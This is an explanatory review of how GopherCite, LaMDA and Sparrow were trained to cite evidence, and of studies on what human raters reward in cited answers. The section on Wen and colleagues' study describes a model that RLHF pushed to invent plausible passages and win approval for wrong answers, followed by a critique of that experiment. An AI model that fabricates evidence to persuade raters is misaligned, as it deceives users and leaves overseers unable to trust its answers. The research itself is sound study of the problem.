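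GopherCite's reward model was trained to predict both which answer raters would prefer and whether they would find an answer supported and plausible, with equal weight on each. WebGPT's reward model was trained only on overall judgments, so GopherCite's received more direct training on support. But its input was limited to the question, the claim and the chosen quote, because the team wanted it to have the same information as the raters. If the next sentence on the page calls the quoted statement a myth, that sentence is available to neither the raters nor the reward model.

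Reinforcement learning used the reward model's scores, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also applied a fixed penalty for mechanical faults, such as an empty claim, a misquotation or a title that did not match any retrieved page.

### How often raters accepted the answers

The main measure was the share of questions for which raters found GopherCite's answer both plausible and supported. Several raters judged each answer, and the majority decided.

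| Answers | Natural Questions (115) | ELI5 (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised model, best-of-64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, best-of-*n* | 74.8% ± 6.7 (*n* = 64) | 66.9% ± 7.0 (*n* = 16) |
| Human gold answer and passage | 83.5% ± 5.7 | none |

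The margins are 90% confidence intervals, which the team calculated from the share *p* of good answers and the number of questions *n*:

$$\pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 80% of 115 questions this gives a margin of 6.1 points. The margins are wide because the test sets are small. GopherCite's best result on Natural Questions is 92 answers and the human result is 96, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gain from best-of-64 is far too large to be chance. Reinforcement learning raised the first answer's score by about ten points on both sets. The intervals overlap, but similar gains on two different sets of questions make a real effect likely.

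When the reward model selected from many attempts, reinforcement learning seemed to hurt performance on Natural Questions and improve it on ELI5. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the attempts less varied, as the WebGPT team also thought, and point out that four-fifths of the questions used in reinforcement learning came from ELI5. They did not test either explanation. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the reinforcement-learned model fell as the number of attempts grew, which might be a mild case of overoptimisation.

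As baselines, the team paired the correct human answers to the Natural Questions items with different quotes. Raters passed 3.5% of these answers when the quote was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia page, 19.1% when it was the page's first sentence, 51.3% when it was the sentence that best matched the words of the question and answer, and 83.5% when it was the human-selected passage. The answers were the same every time, so the 80-point range is due entirely to how well the quotes supported them. Raters evidently did read the quotes, but this also means that a true answer can fail nearly every time if its quote is poor.

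Filtering the questions also pushed the scores both up and down. For Natural Questions, the team removed any question that overlapped with the training data, so the model couldn't simply recall an answer. But it kept only questions for which annotators had found both a short answer and a supporting passage in Wikipedia, so every question was answerable with a quote. This left 307 questions. Raters could skip questions, and the reported results cover the 115 for which every system had a rated answer. If raters tended to skip confusing questions, the remaining ones were easier than average.

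To compare GopherCite's answers fairly with human ones on ELI5, the team used only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link. It also dropped questions whose top answers were very long or very short, or whose top Google results led back to the forum. Menick and colleagues say that the remaining questions were better posed and easier to answer with support, and that the human answers were better than usual. The 66.9% therefore comes from a favourable sample of ELI5. The team also chose the number of attempts (64 for one set and 16 for the other) using results on these same test questions, which probably makes the best figures slightly too high.

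The ELI5 gain is more convincing than the Natural Questions gain in one respect. The raters who graded the final Natural Questions answers came from the same pool that produced the training data, so the reward model may have learned their particular tastes. The team recruited new raters for ELI5, and the share of answers rated both supported and plausible still rose by 30 points.

GopherCite did less well in direct comparisons with human answers. Raters preferred it to the gold answer and passage 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and to the Reddit answers 42.9% of the time on ELI5. WebGPT had won 69% of its comparisons with Reddit answers, but Menick and colleagues warn that the two studies' questions, raters and procedures differed too much to compare these figures directly. GopherCite's raters often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content.

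None of these results measures how many of the answers were true. DeepMind's summary describes the 80% as questions that GopherCite answered correctly and with satisfactory evidence, which is a stronger claim than the ratings support. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a podcast interview with one of GopherCite's developers, the host asked how many of the supported and plausible answers were correct. Irving replied that the team had not computed a good estimate, but thought that false ones were quite infrequent. That is believable for Natural Questions, because a correct quote from the right Wikipedia page is usually enough to establish the answer, but it is harder to judge for ELI5.

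### Declining to answer

The reward model also lets GopherCite decline questions. The developer sets a minimum score, and if the highest-scoring attempt falls below it, the system returns "I don't know". Raising the minimum reduces the number of answers but increases the share that are good. When GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to Natural Questions were supported and plausible, as were more than 80% of its answers to ELI5.

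Suppose GopherCite receives 100 questions like those in the Natural Questions set. If it answers all of them, readers get 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it declines the 30 with the lowest scores, and 90% of the other 70 answers are good, readers get 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. It withholds 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. Declining 30 questions at random would withhold only about 6 bad answers, so the scores do help identify bad answers, although most of the withheld answers are good.

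At these rates, declining is worthwhile if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good (17 divided by 13). That is surely true in medicine but may not be in a pub quiz. Declining looks better on ELI5, where it reduces 67 good and 33 bad answers to about 56 and 14, withholding 11 good answers and 19 bad ones.

The team compared this method with a simpler one that uses the probability the language model gave to its own answer. The reward model was better at separating good answers from bad ones, so the raters' judgements had added information that the model's own confidence lacked. With abstention, GopherCite also scored higher than the human answers on Natural Questions, which scored 83.5%. But the human answers covered every question, and Menick and colleagues left testing how people would do if they could also decline to future work.

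A low score predicts that raters would reject the answer, so abstaining on low scores does not filter out false answers that raters would accept. GopherCite gave a great many such answers on TruthfulQA.

### Supported but false

For TruthfulQA, Menick and colleagues used the supervised model with best-of-16 sampling and did not let it decline to answer. Raters first judged, as usual, whether each claim was plausible and supported by its quote. In a separate test, raters saw the claim without its quote, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative. The baseline was Gopher before any of this training, with the plain question-and-answer prompt that Lin and colleagues had used for GPT-3.

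| Model | Supported and plausible | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | no quotes | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

On these questions, most of the GopherCite answers that raters accepted as plausible and supported were false. Raters accepted 59.3% of the answers, but only 22.4% of all answers were true. Even if raters accepted every true answer, about 37% of all answers were accepted but false, which is at least three in five of those accepted.

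The share of true answers fell from 31.0% for Gopher to 22.4% for GopherCite, mostly because GopherCite almost never gave answers that were true but uninformative. Such answers made up 9.8% of all Gopher's answers and nearly a third of its true ones. The share that was both true and informative barely changed, from 21.2% to 22.2%. Training with quotes replaced evasions with answers that were mostly false, and brought no measurable gain in answers that were both true and informative. Readers would still have seen more false answers, which rose from 69.0% to 77.6% of the total.

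Two examples show how a claim can be supported but false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported, but untrue. Lin and colleagues count only literal truth about the real world, so claims that hold only within a tradition or belief system count as false.

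A reader who saw the whole answer would be less misled than the score of 22.4% suggests, because the truth ratings ignored the quotes. In the first answer, for example, the quote makes it obvious that "wings" is a slogan. It is unclear how much less misled readers would be overall, because Menick and colleagues do not break the results down by topic. TruthfulQA also has questions on health and law, where a confident quote could do real harm.

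Raters caught some bad evidence. Asked about the lines on a person's palm, GopherCite quoted a humorous article and answered, "It means you are a heartless pig." Raters rejected this answer as implausible, unsupported and untrue.

Strictly speaking, the raters should have rejected "wings", because their instructions said not to mark a claim as supported if they knew it to be false. Their comments suggest they realised such claims were not literally true. Menick and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the absence of slogans, satire and fiction from the training material, which meant that the checks on rating quality had never exposed the problem. Clearer instructions and deliberately awkward examples could presumably fix some of it.

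### True answers with nothing to quote

Menick and colleagues also describe a deeper problem that better instructions would not solve. GopherCite must support its claim with a quote, but hardly anyone has published a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. The slogan saying that it does is all over the web. A false claim with a loosely fitting quote may therefore pass the test for support, while a true claim with no suitable quote fails. The reward model learns this pattern from the raters, and best-of-16 sampling then favours the false claim.

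The example is imperfect, because a page that lists the drink's ingredients would support a true answer about caffeine and sugar. But a system like this generally depends on somebody having written a correction. When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" because it found an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%. Such a system should do best on misconceptions that are well known enough to have been debunked, and worst on those that seem too silly to need correcting.

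Some true statements are hard to support with a quote for other reasons. Supporting the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require the occupations of all the presidents. The paper also gives the example that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", which anyone could check by counting but no passage states. GopherCite can also use only one quote per answer, so it cannot combine facts from separate pages. For example, it could not support an answer about George Harrison's age when his first solo album was released if his birthday and the release date were on different pages.

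Menick and colleagues argue that a list of approved sources would not be enough either, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic. GopherCite can also cherry-pick evidence, as WebGPT can, or present one side of a dispute as settled fact. Irving said in the AXRP interview that a single quote was never supposed to be enough. The team had focused on giving one quote so that later systems could use several and have an opponent respond with its own.

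Menick and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for the Red Bull question, in which the system asks the user whether they want a literal answer or one that is true in the world of the advertisement. This would require a model that can hold a conversation and a user patient enough to take part in it.

### Why WebGPT gained on TruthfulQA and GopherCite did not

Both systems searched the live web, learned from human preferences and showed their evidence. Their results on TruthfulQA were nonetheless very different:

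| Share of answers | GPT-3, plain prompt | WebGPT, best-of-64 | Gopher, plain prompt | GopherCite, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20% | 75% | 31% | 22% |
| True and informative | 18% | 54% | 21% | 22% |
| True but uninformative | 2% | 21% | 10% | 0% |

WebGPT leads by about 53 points in truth, and about 21 of those come from uninformative answers (last row). Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite always to answer directly and left abstention to the separate threshold, which they did not use here. They note that WebGPT's demonstrations included answers that dodge the question. WebGPT's answers were also cut off at 50 tokens, which may have left some without their main point. But the remaining 32 points are a difference in answers that were both true and informative, so dodging cannot explain them.

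The choice of baseline does not explain the gap either. TruthfulQA's filtering disadvantaged GPT-3 but not Gopher, which makes WebGPT's improvement over GPT-3 look somewhat larger than it should. But GPT-3 and Gopher were only three points apart in the share of answers that were both true and informative, while WebGPT and GopherCite were 32 points apart.

Differences in scoring are harder to rule out. Different people scored the two systems, using different procedures. GopherCite's raters worked from the reference answers and saw a bare claim, often only a word or two, while WebGPT's scorers read up to 50 tokens of prose. No one has had the same people score both sets of answers. A change of scorers could easily move the results by a few points, though a 32-point shift would be large.

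That leaves the differences in how the systems worked. Any explanation based on these is conjecture, because neither team changed one feature at a time. One possible explanation is the choice of sources, which Nakano and colleagues credit for WebGPT's gain. Bing's filtering cannot fully explain the difference, since GopherCite used Google. But WebGPT could rephrase its search, reject a page and try another, whereas GopherCite searched for the question exactly as written. A search for what Red Bull gives you will tend to find the slogan. Menick and colleagues say that their system treated all search results as trustworthy, and they list the trustworthiness of sources among the problems to solve.

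The instructions to raters may have mattered as much. WebGPT's raters had to consider the quality of each reference, and they could accept common knowledge without one. Under those rules, a model can say that an energy drink will not make anyone fly without being penalized for it. GopherCite's raters had to require a quote for everything and assume the source was correct. This explanation fits the Red Bull and *Fahrenheit 451* examples well, but the team picked those two answers to illustrate the problem, and nobody has retrained GopherCite under WebGPT's rules.

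The form of the answers could also have mattered. A WebGPT answer is a paragraph, with room to explain that a phrase is a slogan or that a story is fiction. GopherCite learned mostly from short factual questions, where the ideal answer is a name or a date. Its false answer "Wings" would have been true if it had said that Red Bull's slogan promises them. Much of the context for GopherCite's answers was in the quotes, which the truth test removed.

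In 2022, Evans, Lin and Hilton, who built TruthfulQA, compared the newest models on it and offered another reading. They credited OpenAI's large gains to fine-tuning for truthfulness, with both demonstrations and human feedback, and noted that Gopher had received no such fine-tuning. Their comparison included InstructGPT, which improved without a browser. On this view, the quality that raters reward matters more than whether the model shows a source. GopherCite's result fits, since its raters rewarded supported answers and the model produced more of them. But WebGPT's raters also judged support, by a stricter standard, so the explanation still lies partly in the instructions given to raters.

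A later experiment gives some support to the theory about sources. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a much smaller model from Meta, trained to prefer answers with more verbatim text from high-quality collections such as Wikipedia. The training rewarded only an automatic measure of quoting, and no rater judged whether the answers were true or supported. After this training, the model still gave more true answers on TruthfulQA, and more that were both true and informative. Its answers became slightly less informative overall, which suggests that it declined to answer more often. Fine-tuned GPT-3 models scored the answers, and their scores can be less reliable for newer models. Evans and colleagues found signs that such scores had been too high for InstructGPT.

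*Verifiable by Design* attributes the gain to reliance on trustworthy text. If that is right, GopherCite might have done better with more trustworthy pages. Better pages would not have prevented every error, because Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could select misleading evidence even from authoritative collections. In the Red Bull example, the page accurately reported the slogan from the company's advertisements, and GopherCite copied it correctly.

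## LaMDA and Sparrow: evidence in conversation

GopherCite had to quote something in every answer, even when nobody had published a suitable page. In its March summary of the system, DeepMind (2022) acknowledged that not every claim needs a quotation. Most people would find constant quotation absurd in conversation. If someone writes "I love Eurovision", a good reply may contain no checkable fact. A chatbot therefore has to decide when to look something up as well as what to cite.

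*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a Google chatbot that learned to check its own drafts by imitating people who had checked them. DeepMind's Sparrow, published in September 2022, learned instead from raters who chose between replies with and without evidence. Developers have since moved much of the grading from people to automatic checkers.

### Look-ups as training data

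LaMDA's largest version has 137 billion parameters. Half of its original training data was dialogue from public forums, so its replies were fluent but often contained made-up claims. Before trying to fix this, Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) hold fact-seeking conversations with one another. The workers made well-supported claims more often when they had a search tool, so the team decided to train LaMDA to use one too.

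A crowdworker either chatted with LaMDA or read an earlier conversation turn by turn, and asked up to three questions about each of the model's statements:

1. Does it contain a claim that might need an outside source?
2. Is the claim about something other than the character LaMDA is improvising?
3. Does it go beyond common sense?

If any answer was no, the crowdworker marked the statement as good and moved on. Otherwise the crowdworker researched the claim and could rewrite the statement, adding web addresses for anything that came from the open web. Crowdworkers typed their queries into the same text-only service that LaMDA would later use, so each look-up gave the model a complete example to imitate: the doubtful statement, the query, its result and the corrected version.

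The team collected about 40,000 turns of this kind. Crowdworkers also labelled 9,000 turns for whether the model had made its queries and corrections properly. These data resemble WebGPT's demonstrations more than its comparisons, because nobody asked the crowdworkers which of two cited replies they liked better. So LaMDA had less opportunity than WebGPT to learn which citations impress people.

However, this procedure could miss popular misconceptions. If three crowdworkers all thought they knew a claim was true, the team treated it as common knowledge and skipped the search. That saves time on claims such as horses having four legs, but three people can also wrongly believe that we use only 10% of our brains. TruthfulQA tests such misconceptions.

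### Drafting, searching and revising

LaMDA drafts a reply before it searches, whereas WebGPT and GopherCite retrieve text first. LaMDA's toolset sends each query to a calculator, a translator and a search system, then joins their outputs.

The model learned two tasks from the crowdworkers' examples. In the first, it reads the conversation and its own draft reply and writes a query. In the second, it also reads the result, then either writes a revised reply or sends another query. The first word of its output, "TS" or "User", determines whether the rest goes to the toolset or the user. In one example, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search returns 35, and the revised reply gives 35.

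In a longer example, LaMDA drafted a reply claiming that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is very unlikely, since Miró had been famous for decades before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for both names twice. Neither result mentioned any influence on Miró, but the second mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The final reply dropped Miró, included the flower arranging and linked to the page.

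LaMDA replaced the claim about Miró because the search found no support for it, not because the search refuted it. This cautious policy will also discard some true claims. The new claim came from the linked page, so this citation is faithful. If the search had only confirmed the draft, LaMDA could have attached a link to something it was going to say anyway.

### What LaMDA's scores measured

The team tested LaMDA on 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia, the same collection in which Rashkin and colleagues found so few human replies fully supported. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and the majority decided. The paper defines three measures:

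- **Groundedness:** of the replies that make claims about the outside world, the share whose claims authoritative sources can support.
- **Informativeness:** the share of *all* replies that contain such supported claims. "That's a great idea" leaves groundedness unchanged but lowers informativeness.
- **Citation accuracy:** of the replies that make explicit claims about the outside world, leaving out well-known facts, the share that give the web addresses of their sources.

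The term "citation accuracy" is misleading here. It usually means the share of citations that support their claims, but LaMDA's 65% is the share of replies needing a link that included one, and a link to the wrong page could still count.

LaMDA's groundedness score is closer to a measure of factuality than GopherCite's support ratings, which raters gave without searching. LaMDA's raters had instructions to verify every factual claim with a search tool, and to answer no if anything departed from the general consensus or a link would not open. They could use any reliable source, not just the one LaMDA had cited, so the score is a poor measure of whether LaMDA's links backed its claims.

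The table compares three stages of the largest model. The first and last columns of percentages are calculated from the published scores. For example, dividing 62.3 by 73.2 shows that about 85% of the finished model's replies made a claim about the outside world.

| Version | Replies with an outside claim | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
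| Untuned | 71% | 57.9% | 41.3% | 30% |
| Tuned for quality and safety | 74% | 67.9% | 50.5% | 24% |
| Also tuned to use the toolset (LaMDA) | 85% | 73.2% | 62.3% | 23% |

Groundedness rose by 15 points, but 10 of those came before LaMDA was trained to look anything up. The quality training may have taught it to favor accurate replies. Raters judged whether replies made sense and were instructed to reject anything factually wrong. LaMDA learned to predict these ratings and used its predictions to choose among candidate replies. Thoppilan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

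Learning to use the toolset then had a different effect. LaMDA made factual claims more often, and the share of all replies with supported claims rose by 12 points. The share with unsupported claims fell by only about one point, or eight replies in 784. These figures may somewhat understate the benefit of the training, because a single bad detail made a whole reply fail, and a reply with more facts has more chances to fail.

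Together, both kinds of tuning raised the groundedness of the 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA to 64.6%, higher than that of the untuned version 17 times its size.

Crowdworkers who wrote replies using search tools still did far better than LaMDA on both groundedness and informativeness. LaMDA beat them on informativeness only when they had to work from memory. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that their human baseline may be weak, since the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write excellent replies. Better-trained and more motivated writers with search tools might therefore have outperformed LaMDA by even more.

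A second experiment, which used different conversations, comes closer to testing whether users got correct answers. The team had LaMDA play Mount Everest and teach people about the mountain. Raters counted a reply as helpful only if their own searches confirmed the information and they found it useful. LaMDA's replies passed 65% of the time, compared with 18% for the untuned model in the same role. Some of that gap is unrelated to accuracy. For example, when a user asked the untuned model how tall it was, it refused to answer because the user was probably unworthy of knowing.

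When LaMDA played Mount Everest, it still stated facts that raters could not trace to any known source in about 30% of its replies, compared with 23% in the main test. A version that recommended music gave a broken link in about 7% of replies, after the team had ranked replies with YouTube links higher.

LaMDA also made simple mistakes in answers that cited sources. When a user asked how many of 184,624 apples would remain after giving 18,371 away, LaMDA answered "6" instead of 166,253 and linked to a homework-help site. LaMDA had a calculator and had just added two large numbers correctly, but it failed to turn the word problem into a suitable query. Thoppilan and colleagues say their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

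### How Sparrow learned when to show evidence

Sparrow started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and could search Google. During training, raters talked with it and chose the best of several replies. When evidence was an option, they typically saw four replies, two that drew on search results and two that did not. The search results appeared next to the replies that used them.

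If Sparrow's raters consistently preferred replies with evidence for a certain kind of question, a reward model could learn that such questions call for a search. If they preferred one cited reply to another, it could learn which searches find useful text and which replies fit that text. LaMDA's crowdworkers had followed an explicit checklist, but Sparrow's raters could choose the reply they preferred.

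The same flexibility makes the signal harder to interpret. A rater might choose a cited reply because the evidence showed it was correct, or only because the source made it look more trustworthy, and the reward model is trained on the same choice either way.

DeepMind also wrote a list of rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person. Raters tried to trick the model into breaking a particular rule and then judged whether it had. DeepMind used these judgements to train a second reward model, which estimates whether the latest reply in a conversation breaks a given rule. Asking raters about one rule at a time produced more specific judgements than asking whether a reply was good in general.

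Sparrow used the two reward models together. To answer a user, it could draft eight replies, four with evidence and four without, and return the one with the best combined score for preference and rule-following. Reinforcement learning also rewarded both. A reply with excellent evidence could therefore score lower than a plainer one if it broke a rule, such as by giving harmful advice. Sparrow needed no separate mechanism to decide when to cite, since it showed evidence whenever a reply with evidence scored highest.

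The rule training made Sparrow harder to misuse. DeepMind (2022) reported that participants trying to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded 8% of the time, and that the original dialogue model had broken them roughly three times as often. This result concerns Sparrow's conduct, not its factuality. VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* reported that Geoffrey Irving, who had also worked on GopherCite, called Sparrow a proof of concept that was not ready for release.

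### What the 78% covers

In Sparrow's best-known result, 78% of the answers it gave with evidence were plausible and supported by that evidence. DeepMind's announcement describes this as the rate "when asked a factual question", which sounds as if it covers every such question. If Sparrow answered 100 factual questions and showed evidence for 80 of them, a 78% rate would mean about 62 plausible, supported answers, and the 20 answers without evidence would not count towards the score.

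Participants judged these answers by the same two criteria that GopherCite's raters used. DeepMind called the result a big improvement over its baseline models but acknowledged that Sparrow still sometimes hallucinated facts or gave off-topic answers.

Sparrow's raters judged the evidence in front of them, while LaMDA's did their own searches, so Sparrow's 78% is not a rate of true answers and should not be ranked against LaMDA's 73.2%. An answer copied accurately from an outdated page would probably pass Sparrow's test, but it would fail LaMDA's if a rater found newer information. A true answer with an irrelevant snippet would probably fail Sparrow's test and pass LaMDA's.

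Sparrow's figure is also close to GopherCite's 80% on Natural Questions, but GopherCite's test set included only questions that a Wikipedia passage could answer. Sparrow's participants asked their questions in conversation, with no guarantee that a suitable source existed. Sparrow's score may well have been harder to achieve, although the two systems were not tested on the same questions.

### Replies that have no source

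Some replies have no source because they are not about the outside world. A LaMDA user who asked for Ford's share price got the correct figure. When the user then asked whether to buy the stock, LaMDA suggested consulting a financial adviser. Even a web page that supported a prediction about Ford could not establish what this user ought to do with their money.

Claims that a chatbot makes about itself are harder to handle. Thoppilan and colleagues exempted them from groundedness because a model playing a character may say that it baked three cakes last week. But someone who does not realise that the model is playing a character may believe it. In one exchange about pickled cucumbers, LaMDA said that it usually fermented its own for a couple of hours, and linked to a recipe. The recipe may be good, but it cannot support LaMDA's claim, because LaMDA has never made pickles. Sparrow's rule against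 claiming to be a person addresses this problem more directly, by discouraging such claims instead of exempting them from checks.

In conversation, a model can also contradict its own evidence. A user asked LaMDA when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon, a loaded question like those that had caused problems for WebGPT. LaMDA replied that there was no evidence he ever had, and linked to a page about his 1961 space flight. When asked again, it did not change its answer. The user then asked what the point was of going to space without going to the moon, and LaMDA said that some people enjoy the experience and that "you can collect stuff in space". When the user asked what Gagarin had collected, LaMDA said he had brought back rock samples from the moon.

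## What human judges reward in a cited answer

Sparrow's reward model was trained to predict which replies raters chose, but those choices don't show whether raters preferred a cited reply because the evidence supported it or because a link looked reassuring. Other researchers have since studied freelancers working under a time limit, visitors to a public website and participants in an online survey, all quite unlike Sparrow's raters. These experiments measured different things, and some have little to do with training, so their combined results don't prove that citations fool people.

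### Three minutes to judge an argument

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model right more often or only more convincing. They used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Several people with no time limit had already identified the correct answer, so the team could score every response without relying on the raters under study.

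The model had to pick an option and argue for it. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 example arguments and then applied reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. They trained the task-specific one on 8,525 human judgements of arguments about this kind of question. They trained the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' replies to their own prompts.

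Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers to evaluate the results and kept 35, dropping those who did very badly in practice rounds or agreed with everything. These raters saw the question, the passage, both options, and the model's choice and argument. They had three minutes, and reading a whole passage would take about 15, so they could do little more than look for the parts the argument mentioned. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The evaluation covered 250 questions, and the raters did not know whether an argument came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

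| Reward model | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times. Correctness barely changed. After the task-specific training, raters misjudged more than half of the answers, partly because "not sure" counted as a rejection. They must also have rejected more of the correct answers than before, since a six-point rise in approval is too small to explain a sixteen-point rise in errors.

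Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. Raters used their full three minutes both before and after training. A parallel experiment with programming problems had a similar outcome.

The raters' comments help explain what went wrong. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version invented it more plausibly. For a question about open-access journals, it made up a passage full of economic statistics, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics" pointed to that answer. WebGPT's and GopherCite's checks for exact quotation would have blocked the made-up passage, but they would not catch misleading lines taken from the real one, which the trained model also used. For one science-fiction story, it wrongly argued that the planet's rulers were aliens and not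 robots, and a rater wrote that it "provides the evidence needed".

Wen and colleagues also trained a version rewarded only for choosing the correct option. On 160 of the questions it was right more often, and the increase in wrong answers that raters accepted was much smaller. But raters were hardly more willing to approve its answers, because its explanations were no better and often left them unsure. A developer who tracked only approval would have had little reason to prefer the more accurate model.

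### The story the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The reward models never received the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so the scores could reflect how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was correct.

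The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A model that usually lacks this information can gain little except by making better arguments. When the researchers reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

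The critics then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B (which accepts longer inputs), had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the level of guessing.

The missing text was only part of the cause. When Chandna and colleagues removed it again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. One of those changes is particularly relevant to citations because it told the reward model to distrust any quote that did not match the story word for word. This is similar to GopherCite's constrained sampling, which guarantees that quotes are verbatim. Chandna and colleagues did not test this change separately.

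Their critique is also limited, as they did not rerun the task-specific version or repeat the study with human raters. They also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but they doubt whether this experiment can show how often ordinary training has that effect.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They argue that real raters with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer, and that a reward model without the story simulates this. They add that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that training software commonly truncates them.

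This defence is weaker because the original paper presented the setup as a standard pipeline. An appendix table does leave the story out of the reward models' inputs, but it also leaves it out of the trained model's inputs, so readers could not have worked out what each model was given.

The critics' argument about training is more convincing, because a model that could have scored higher by being right might never have learned to argue so deceptively. But their account doesn't quite explain why the version rewarded only for correct choices became more accurate. If it trained on the same shortened stories, those stories must have contained some useful information.

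The critique weakens the findings about people much less, because hurried people are poor judges of a well-argued wrong answer, regardless of how the model learned to argue. The human raters did have the story in front of them, and they still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. They had accepted more than 40% even before reinforcement learning.

How well a reward model can judge a cited answer depends largely on how much of the source it is given. GopherCite's reward model had an advantage over the one in this experiment because it could compare the claim with the quote, though not with the rest of the page.

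### Supporting and irrelevant citations in Search Arena

In March 2025 Chatbot Arena opened a tab called Search Arena for models that can search the web. Over seven weeks, visitors held 24,069 conversations there and cast 12,652 votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed what the preferred answers had in common.

These visitors had no training and no instructions about support. Three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Only 19% of the questions were simple factual look-ups. The rest were requests for things like recommendations, analysis or creative writing, where the better answer is not necessarily the truer one.

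The analysis relies on the same formula that turns raters' comparisons into a reward model, but adds features that a researcher can count. For citations it looks like this:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = s_A - s_B + \beta_1 \Delta_{\text{supporting}} + \beta_2 \Delta_{\text{irrelevant}} + \beta_3 \Delta_{\text{contradicting}}$$

*s* is each model's general strength, and each Δ is the difference between the two answers in the number of citations of a given kind, rescaled to a common unit. The regression finds the values of *s* and β that best fit the votes. A positive β means that answers with more citations of that kind tended to win, after accounting for the models' general strength.

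The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two models are equally strong and differ only in a one-unit lead for model A in supporting citations, the formula gives A a 57.1% chance of winning the vote. The same lead in irrelevant citations gives A a 56.8% chance. Miroyan and colleagues found no significant association between votes and citations that contradicted the claim.

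The team took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of question, 780 in all, and downloaded more than 20,000 web documents. A Gemini model then split the answers into claims with their links, and labelled each page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. Experts checked some of the labels, but the paper gives no error rate. If the model often confused supporting and irrelevant pages, the two coefficients would look more alike than they should.

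Miroyan and colleagues' conclusion that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations is stronger than their data can support. They call the analysis "purely correlational". Users also preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334), which have room for more citations of every kind, and the researchers do not report a citation regression that adjusts for length.

Some of the "irrelevant" citations the team inspected linked to loosely related pages, and others supported a slightly different claim. A true statement with a badly chosen link can still be useful to the person who asked, so a visitor who votes for it has not necessarily been fooled.

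Another of the team's experiments suggests that visitors respond to content as well as to links. The team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in the main Chatbot Arena, where people do not expect a model to search, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well over 544 comparisons, but visitors significantly preferred the version with search on factual look-ups.

The votes are a poor guide to accuracy. The team gave ten of the search models 500 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. All ten scored between 89% and 93%, but their win rates in Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. The least popular model scored 91.2% on the test, slightly higher than the most popular, at 90.6%. A harder test might separate the models better and show a closer connection between votes and accuracy.

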